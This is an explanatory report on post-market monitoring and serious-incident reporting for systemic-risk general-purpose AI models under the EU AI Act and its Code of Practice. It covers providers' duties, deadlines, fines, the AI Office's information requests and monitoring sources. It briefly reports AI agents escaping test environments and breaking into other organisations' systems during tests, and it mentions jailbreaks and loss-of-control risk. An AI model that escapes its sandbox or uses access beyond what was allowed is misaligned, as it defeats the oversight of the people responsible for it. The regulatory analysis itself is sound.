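# Post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

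## The models, the Code and the bodies involved

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 55, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and reduce the models' large-scale risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents, such as a death or an irreversible breakdown of critical infrastructure, to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail for companies that choose to sign it. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories keep monitoring a model after release (post-market monitoring) and track serious incidents so that they can report them in time.

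### Models and systems

A general-purpose AI model is the trained core of products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The legal definition, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different applications. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before market release. Generality is hard to measure, so the amount of computation used in training serves as a working test. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) gives the threshold as 10^23 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications.

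An AI system is the working product around the model. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Adding an interface is usually what turns a model into a system. The European Commission counts AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, as systems because they typically contain at least one general-purpose model and usually have some kind of interface.

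The distinction between models and systems matters because the Act attaches different duties to each. Article 55 covers models, while the separate rules for "high-risk" uses, in fields such as critical infrastructure, cover systems. A company that builds its own model into its own product has both sets of duties. According to a recital (a passage of the Act's explanatory preamble) on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, the model counts as being on the market once the product is, and the duties for models continue alongside those for systems. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, yet Article 55 requires the provider of the model to report such incidents, even though that provider may have had no part in building the system that failed.

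### When a model carries systemic risk

Article 55 covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most powerful models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

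*Article 51*, in the European Commission's text that includes the July 2026 amendments, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The capability test changes over time because it refers to what the best models can do at the time. The Act therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the one for general-purpose models. CSET's July 2025 examples of models above it were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

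Compute measures what went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do, so the threshold is provisional. *Recital 111* states that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that capability benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51 gives the European Commission the power to make those changes.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it, so the two-week period can start before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission's July 2025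 guidelines link that argument to the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, including one below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the quality or size of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13*). The European Commission also names the number of users, scalability and access to tools, so a widely used model could qualify because of its reach as well as its capabilities. A provider can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation, and only if it has new reasons. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of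 trade secrets.

### From the model to the hospital

Suppose that a company trains a large language model and offers it to businesses across the EU. It is the model's *provider* because it developed the model and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or for payment. A second company builds an app on the model that drafts summaries of patients' notes. It is a *downstream provider* because it integrates a model into an AI system. A hospital that buys the app for its doctors is the *deployer*, a person or body that uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Another company might train the provider's model further on medical texts (fine-tuning) and pass the changed version to the app maker. That company is a *downstream modifier* in the Code's vocabulary.

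One company can hold several of these roles. The Act counts a firm as a downstream provider whether it builds on its own model or licenses someone else's, so a developer that runs a chatbot on its own model is both the model's provider and a downstream provider.

If the app leaves an allergy out of a summary and a patient comes to serious harm, the hospital will probably know first. The app maker may hear of it through a complaint. The model's provider is two steps away and may have only a record of the text going in and out. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) therefore includes cooperation with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers among its principles, and mentions agreements to share information as one means.

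### Who supervises whom

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. It is legally a function of the Commission, and the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. Its enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

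National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The most relevant here are the market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints to check products on its market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, as amended in July 2026, the AI Office is now exclusively competent for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. In the hospital example, a national authority would supervise the independent app maker. If the model's provider had built the app, the AI Office would as a rule supervise both the model and the app. Exceptions include systems related to products under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, so a national authority would probably still supervise an app that counts as a medical device.

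The two levels depend on each other for information. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model it is built on, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant.

Several bodies advise these supervisors. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model poses systemic risk. The AI Board brings the member states together. An Advisory Forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests, and held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

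The AI Office has already used its investigatory powers to ask about monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. In November the Commission put further questions to two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, it asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

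### The Code and its Safety and Security chapter

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Safety and Security chapter lists nine of them, the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups. Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the groups. Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung were the vice-chairs.

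The chapter consists of ten Commitments, each a duty, with numbered Measures that set out how to meet it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes them in plain language. In brief, a signatory commits to:

1. adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk, and keep it up to date;
2. identify the systemic risks that stem from the model;
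3. analyse each of them, which includes post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5;
4. decide, against criteria set in advance, whether the risks are acceptable before going further with development, release or use;
5. put safety mitigations in place, such as filters, refusal training and access in phases;
6. protect the model against unauthorised access and theft;
7. give the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, and update it as the risks change;
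8. assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company and provide the resources for it;
9. track, document and report serious incidents;
10. keep records of this work and publish summaries where reducing systemic risk requires it.

The earlier duties in the list depend on the later ones. Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess risk continuously throughout the model's life. They draw on quick evaluations at set trigger points, on post-market monitoring and on information about serious incidents, and they widen the assessment or carry out a full one when the results justify it.

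Signatories must look for systemic risks of many kinds, but the chapter names four that they have to assess in every case. CSET lists them as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats:** the model could help somebody to cause an attack or accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model reliably.
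- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** somebody could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of a few in powerful positions.

Evaluation before release cannot settle any of the four for good. Evaluators may miss an existing ability, new capabilities may appear after the assessment, and users may find ways around the safeguards. Measure 4.1 requires safety margins for all three. The conditions of use also change. Samwald and colleagues point to the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, both of which can weaken a safeguard that held in the laboratory. No evaluator can test every product that customers will build. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office presented data on actual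 use as a supplement to evaluations before release, at a July 2026 meeting with companies that had signed the Code. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told journalists that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She was talking about agents that had escaped from test environments, where the developer sets the conditions. A developer is likely to see less once customers have connected the model to their own software.

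### Who has signed

Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. In September 2026 the European Commission's website listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reported that xAI criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach".

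Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, calling it too restrictive, and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developers were not on it either, and none of them had been among the first signatories. The list changes over time. TechInformed counted more than 25 firms in the first round, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

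The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies carry out the monitoring and reporting in the Safety and Security chapter. A firm that has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one may choose not to sign the chapter, or may sign it and name the models to which it will apply the measures. CSET gives four examples of models above the threshold, and the companies that developed them (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic) have all signed the chapter.

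## What the AI Act requires and what signing the Code adds

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives every provider of a systemic-risk model four duties, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The Code adds a Framework, a Model Report, a list of sources to monitor and reporting deadlines set in days. None of these are in Article 55, and only signatories have committed to them.

### The four duties and the Code provisions that rest on them

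The left column below summarizes the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The right column lists the main parts of the Safety and Security chapter that put each duty into practice.

| Article 55(1): binds every provider | The Code: binds signatories only by their own commitment |
|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave) | Model evaluations under Commitment 3, with rules on when to bring in outside evaluators |
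| (b) Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, release or use | Commitments 1 to 5, including post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 |
| (c) Keep track of, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay | Commitment 9, with the contents and deadlines of reports |
| (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Commitment 6, on unauthorised access and theft |

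The legal basis for monitoring after release is point (b). The word "monitoring" does not appear there, but the point covers risks from a model's use, which tests before release cannot settle. Recital 114 of the Act gives post-market monitoring as an example of how to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously, though a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty. Under point (b), a provider must assess the risks that arise in use, but it can choose where to look, how often and with what tools. Measure 3.5 of the Code narrows that choice for signatories and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and rewarding people who find faults.

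Incident reporting has a firmer basis, because point (c) explicitly requires it. The point sets three tasks, so a provider that reports promptly but keeps no records still fails one of them. The report must cover possible corrective measures as well as the incident. The provider must always send it to the AI Office, and to national authorities "as appropriate", a phrase that the article does not define.

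Point (a) requires evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who must do the work, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing". ECO reported that Virkkunen told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, which goes further than point (a). The more definite promise to use independent evaluators is in the Code. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff's testing satisfies point (a), although it would have to convince the Commission that the testing was good enough.

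Article 55(3) also applies the Act's confidentiality rules to any information the authorities obtain under the article, including trade secrets. Without this protection, a company might withhold details for fear of disclosure.

### Where the two-day and five-day limits come from

Article 55's only rule on the timing of incident reports is that providers must make them "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code adds specific limits, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Legal summaries sometimes attribute these limits to the Act, although they are not in its rules for general-purpose models. For example, the law firm BCLP's summary of the Code lists both under "the timelines specified in the EU AI Act".

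The confusion may come from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems and sets limits in days, including a two-day limit for critical infrastructure. Article 73 has no five-day limit.

A company that has not signed the Code has not accepted the two-day limit, and the Commission cannot fine it simply for reporting on the third day. The Code's limits can also change without new legislation. BCLP notes that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, whereas only the EU's legislators can change the Act's words "without undue delay".

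The Act's wording is open, so providers cannot know in advance how long they can take to report an incident. The acceptable delay depends on the harm, what the provider knew and how quickly it could have found out more. The Code gives signatories fixed deadlines instead, and the Commission can use these as a comparison when it judges non-signatories.

### How a provider shows that it complies

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to demonstrate compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice until there is a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Following such a standard has a stronger effect because it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law treats the provider as compliant on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate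 "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The Code carries no presumption of conformity. Its statement of objectives describes it as a guide for demonstrating compliance but says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can therefore still find that a signatory has breached the Act.

Article 56 governs how such codes are drafted and assessed. Under the text adopted in 2024, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting and may invite providers to take part. The AI Office and the AI Board then assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their view of its adequacy. Article 53 contains the basic duties of all general-purpose model providers, such as technical documentation. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules itself under Article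 56 through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law.

Just before that date, the Commission and the member states confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance, according to Al-Ittihad's *بدء تطبيق قواعد الاتحاد الأوروبي على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Their assessment covered only the document and could not have certified any company, because the companies had barely begun to apply the Code. It also left the Code voluntary. The 2024 text of Article 56 gave the Commission a separate power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the Union, but the Commission did not use that power in August 2025.

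Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, supervision of signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. Other providers should explain their methods to the AI Office, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories also discuss how to apply the Code consistently in a standing forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The Taskforce cannot change what Article 55 requires.

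### Three providers after the same kind of incident

Suppose three companies each supply a model with systemic risk, and an AI agent running on each model causes a serious and irreversible failure at an electricity network operator. Each company learns on a Monday that its model was involved. All three have the same legal duty to report the incident without undue delay.

**Provider A** has signed the Code and sends its first report on Tuesday evening, within the two-day limit. It can rely on the Code under Article 55(2), and the AI Office would normally check its conduct against the Code's measures. But if customers had warned A for weeks about similar behaviour and nobody had read the warnings, reporting on time would not rebut the charge that A had failed to assess the risks of the model's use under point (b).

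**Provider B** has also signed, but its first report arrives nine days after it learned of the incident. B has broken its commitment under the Code, but not necessarily the law, because the two-day limit is not in the Act. To find a breach of the Act, the Commission would have to conclude that nine days amounted to undue delay under point (c). B would struggle to dispute that conclusion, since it accepted the two-day limit when it signed and can no longer cite the Code to defend its timing. The Code calls for a first report on reasonable suspicion, so B would have a weak excuse if it argued that its engineers needed a week to separate the model's errors from faults in the operator's software.

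The Commission might have treated B more leniently a year earlier. In the Code's first year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

**Provider C** has not signed, so the two-day limit does not bind it. Suppose its internal procedure allows seven days for every kind of incident and it reports on the sixth. C has followed its own procedure, but that is enough only if the Commission accepts the procedure as adequate. C would have to explain why it took six days to report a failing electricity network when signatories have agreed to report within two. It may find its monitoring easier to justify. If C has developed a reliable way to detect misuse, the Act allows it to rely on that method even if the Code does not mention it.

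Meta is in C's position for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market. An open licence does not release a developer from these duties either. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the Act's exemptions for open-source models concern documentation and do not extend to models with systemic risk.

### When the duties began and what a breach can cost

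The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Article 113(b) as the legal basis for that date and Article 111(3) for the special rules on models already on the market by then. Providers of those models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The later date applies to each model separately, so a developer could owe the AI Office incident reports for a model it released in the autumn of 2025 but not yet for one it released that spring. The later date applies to all four models that CSET named in July 2025 as exceeding the compute threshold. Anyone checking whether a provider should have reported an incident first has to establish which model the product was running on and when that model reached the EU market.

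The amendments of July 2026 did not change this timetable. They postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers explained their practices and received suggestions for improving them. It still prefers these talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, but may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Those powers have applied since 2 August 2026 and include having a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

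Under Article 101, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage sets the ceiling for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Press reports sometimes give a higher ceiling. Financial Express, for instance, cited 7 per cent of turnover, which is the maximum for AI practices that the Act prohibits outright, not for failures under Article 55.

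According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and the size of the fine depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take account of commitments the provider has made under a code of practice, so a signatory's record may affect the amount. Under rules in force since 10 August 2026, a provider can see the Commission's file and comment in writing on its preliminary findings before any decision on a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

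The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe headline, and Financial Express reports that the Commission announced 38 additional posts for the Office as enforcement began. The Office can also learn of breaches from downstream providers, who may lodge a complaint against the model's provider under Article 89(2), and from employees, who can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

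### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, the month its powers began. On 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman as confirming that more than 30 companies had been contacted, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, which fits the spokesman's statement. He was well placed to know because his firm represents model providers before the AI Office. Mondaq's date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from the following weekend, which Boursorama quoted in *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

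Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a recipient because, where the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and must answer only a request made by formal decision, as Mondaq explains. The rule for model providers makes no such distinction. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

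According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received a set of questions on safety, and about 20 received a set on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, but that figure is probably the total for both sets. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

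Besides monitoring after release, the AI Office's safety questions covered what access providers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Along with the questions, it sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation.

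These topics follow the Code more closely than the text of Article 55, which mentions neither outside evaluators nor their recommendations. Mätzler similarly reads the AI Office as expecting companies that have not signed to have complied with the Code's three chapters in another way. That is a stricter standard than "adequate means", because companies would have to meet the Code's contents and could choose only the method. Nobody has yet tested this point in a formal decision or in court.

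A request for information can precede a formal inquiry but does not imply a breach, and every recipient had replied by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Among other things, it asked which models had caused the incidents and, according to Uuk, about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

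The Commission relies heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check them. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

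The extent of the Commission's powers in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is disputed. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 55(1)(b) supports the opposite view, because it expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption is a weaker objection to the questions about monitoring after release, which concern models already on the market.

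## Choosing information sources for monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code states the purpose of post-market monitoring and lists eleven ways to do it. A signatory can leave out any one of the eleven and still keep its commitment, but it has to choose its sources with each systemic risk in mind, because the measure belongs to Commitment 3, under which signatories analyse each risk separately. Sources that work well for cyber offence may be of little use for harmful manipulation.

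### What monitoring is for

The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires monitoring to gather information about whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable. The signatory is therefore looking for evidence against its decision to release the model, which favourable customer reviews do not provide. Suppose it released a model because it judged that amateurs could not use it to carry out a complete cyberattack. Two or three well-documented cases of amateurs doing so would be stronger evidence about that judgement than a million uneventful conversations.

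Monitoring also has to show whether the Model Report needs an update. Every Model Report lists the foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's reasons for release would no longer hold, and that list is probably the best place to start when choosing sources. For example, if those reasons depend on customers not connecting the model to laboratory equipment, monitoring has to cover what customers connect it to.

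The remaining purpose concerns the forecast in a signatory's Framework of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier (a defined level of dangerous capability) its models have reached so far. Users sometimes get more capability from a model than its testers did, for instance by giving it better software tools. If users already reach a level that the forecast placed a year away, the forecast date is too late.

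The wording of the measure is not equally strict throughout:

| Wording | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "will" | Appropriate monitoring of whether risks are acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update; monitoring of the model inside the signatory's own AI systems | The scale and the tools |
| "take into account" | The eleven example methods | Whether to use any particular one |
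| "best efforts" | Information for the timeline estimates | Whether the effort succeeds |

The duty to cover the signatory's own systems is the firmest of these. A company that runs a chatbot and a coding agent on its model has to monitor the model in both products, not only the bare model it sells to developers.

Monitoring must also gather information about the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) "and/or" effects. Read literally, this requires only one of the four. A signatory that covered only one would still have to show that its monitoring was appropriate, which would be difficult if, for example, it tracked test scores and ignored reports of harm.

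Signatories that borrow a template can lose these distinctions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a free template for the Framework, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In it, the company promises to monitor "to the best of our ability" for all three purposes, whereas the Code allows best efforts only for the forecasts. The template also lets a company reduce monitoring for a similarly safe or safer model. The exemption in Measure 3.5 is narrower, since it covers only the access that signatories must give to outside evaluators. METR warns that the template may not fully comply.

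### What this leaves an assessor to check

Monitoring must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An assessor therefore cannot fault a signatory merely for having no bug bounty. Best practice means what providers of systemic-risk models accept as working best, so the minimum rises as the leading companies improve. If most providers that host their own models run automated checks on traffic, a provider that relies on support tickets will need a good explanation for doing so.

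Assessors can check whether a signatory took the eleven methods into account because Measure 10.1 commits signatories to keeping track of their processes, key decisions and justifications for the particular practices they rely on. Signatories may wait to compile this material until the AI Office asks for it, but they should have made the decisions before then. An assessor can go through the eleven methods and ask when the company considered each one and, if it rejected the method, who made that decision and why.

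A more demanding test starts from the Model Report. For each condition that would undermine the reasons for release, the assessor asks which source would reveal it, who reads that source and how quickly the information would reach someone with authority to act. The assessor can also check whether the company already knew about misuse that journalists or the police discovered. One missed case proves little, but several of the same kind suggest that the company is monitoring the wrong sources.

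The public can apply these tests only in part, because the AI Office receives the full Frameworks and everyone else sees summaries. OpenAI's public summary under the Code is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May. It lists information sources but gives no volumes, error rates or review times. Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework. Google has not, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so outsiders have to piece together its practice from several documents, including the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind last revised on 17 April 2026.

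An assessor should compare a provider's monitoring with its risk criteria, as OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation shows. OpenAI argues that measures such as post-release monitoring address many manipulation risks better than pre-release tests do. This is plausible for influence operations, because a laboratory test cannot show whether a network of fake accounts is changing how people vote. But OpenAI's public summary contains no risk tiers for manipulation. It has three for each of the other main risks, and Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four. Without a tier, it is unclear what OpenAI would have to observe before it judged the risk unacceptable. The AI Office may hold a fuller version that makes this clear.

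### Reports from users and affected people

Four of the eleven methods depend on people telling the company what happened: end-user feedback, reporting channels (which may be anonymous), incident reporting forms and regular talks with affected groups. In practice, this means a button under each answer, a web form, a support desk and staff who sort the reports. OpenAI lists support tickets, external reporting forms, warnings from employees, and notices from regulators or the press among the ways it may learn of a safety incident.

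Such reports are good at revealing harm that the affected person can see, such as an agent deleting a company's files or a chatbot encouraging someone in a crisis. They can also reveal problems nobody thought to test for. They often miss deliberate misuse, because a fraudster does not report a successful fraud and the victim may not know that an AI model wrote the message. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because complaints tend to rise after news coverage even when harm has not increased.

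The design of the reporting form matters because a report without the date, the product and the model version may be impossible to match to a log entry. Allowing anonymous reports encourages people who fear their employer to come forward, but investigators cannot ask them follow-up questions unless the channel allows replies. Under Measure 9.1, signatories are to consider the same methods for tracking serious incidents, so one well-designed form can serve both post-market monitoring and incident tracking.

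Reports pose a modest privacy risk to the people who submit them, since they decide what to send, but may also include information about others who had no say. A doctor who reports an error in a summary may paste in the patient's notes, so the form should ask for the shortest extract that shows the fault. Talks with affected groups need little personal data and can uncover gradual harm, for example to a minority language community, but they take months and produce impressions more often than counts.

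### Testers and researchers outside the company

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for faults they can demonstrate. For AI models, a typical fault is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around the model's safeguards. Because the finder has to show the company how to reproduce the fault, staff can test it the same day and search the logs for earlier uses. A bounty report shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Bounties also find only the kinds of fault the company has offered to pay for, and someone who can sell a fault for more elsewhere may never report it.

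Community evaluations and public leaderboards rank models on shared tests or users' votes. They can show that a model has become more capable since release, often because someone has built better software around it. But scores can be inflated if public test questions end up in training data, and a high programming score does not show that anyone has used the model to cause damage. Bounties and leaderboards pose little risk to users' privacy because testers write their own prompts.

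A company can support scientific research to answer questions that the other sources cannot, such as whether months of daily use change people's opinions or make them more dependent. Such a study needs volunteers, a comparison group and time, so it will not give early warning of an attack. Participants can consent to the study, whereas most users whose conversations are logged have not given comparable consent. The company must separately give independent evaluators access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, and it cannot replace that access with a research grant.

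### Forums, software and malware

The Code suggests watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. Analysts can search code-sharing sites for programs that call the model, examine malware for signs that it sends requests to the model while running, and read forums where people share jailbreaks. Google (2026) reports that it follows signals from social media and trusted partners, and OpenAI refers to threat intelligence and reviewing activity outside its platform.

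These sources cover activity that a provider's logs miss, including use through resellers' services, copies of the model on private computers and projects that combine models from different companies. They also have large gaps, partly because competent criminals use private groups. Malware written with a model's help may look the same as malware written by hand, and boasts on a forum may be false. Malware samples also tend to surface only after an attack has begun.

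Monitoring public online spaces affects people who have never used the provider's products. A post on an open forum can be personal data under EU law, which the Code does not override. A provider looking for patterns of use can record the technique and date and leave out the author's name, unless it has a particular reason to investigate that person.

### The provider's own records

The remaining three methods use information that only the provider has. A provider that hosts its model can record inputs and outputs, and the Code suggests doing this with techniques that preserve privacy. In a typical arrangement, software removes names, addresses and account numbers from the text, and then another model sorts each conversation by topic or briefly summarises it. Analysts see counts and summaries for groups of similar conversations, and open an original only for a stated reason. The provider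 deletes the raw text after a fixed period.

Metadata, or information about a conversation other than its content, can reveal a lot by itself. For example, an account that sends 40,000 nearly identical requests overnight is probably run by a program, whatever the requests contain. The Code also mentions watermarks, which are faint patterns in the model's output that let the provider recognise its text or images later. Watermarks help trace material that has already spread, unless someone has altered it too heavily.

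Logs cover far more activity than any other source. Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to examine logs for known and emerging patterns of use, though its account of detecting misuse covers consumer products, not businesses that use its models through the cloud. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), automated detection, human review and investigations. The main weakness of logs is that they record only the conversation, so a provider can see a request for a persuasive letter but not what happened to the person who received it. METR adds that a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and spread them over several models, and that a ban may come only after serious harm.

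The privacy risk is also highest here, because people tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their colleagues. Removing names only partly protects them, since a description of a rare illness in a small town may be enough to identify somebody. Contracts can also limit what the provider is able to monitor. If a hospital buys a service on the condition that the provider keeps no text, the provider has only metadata and the hospital's own reports.

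Signatories may also record breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. This takes little extra work because the company already investigates accounts before closing them. It should keep tracking the case after the ban, since the attacker may open another account or finish the attack with a competitor's model. The company should also record the dangerous requests its filters block. Without a record, a filter may still reduce the risk, but the company will not know how often people make such requests.

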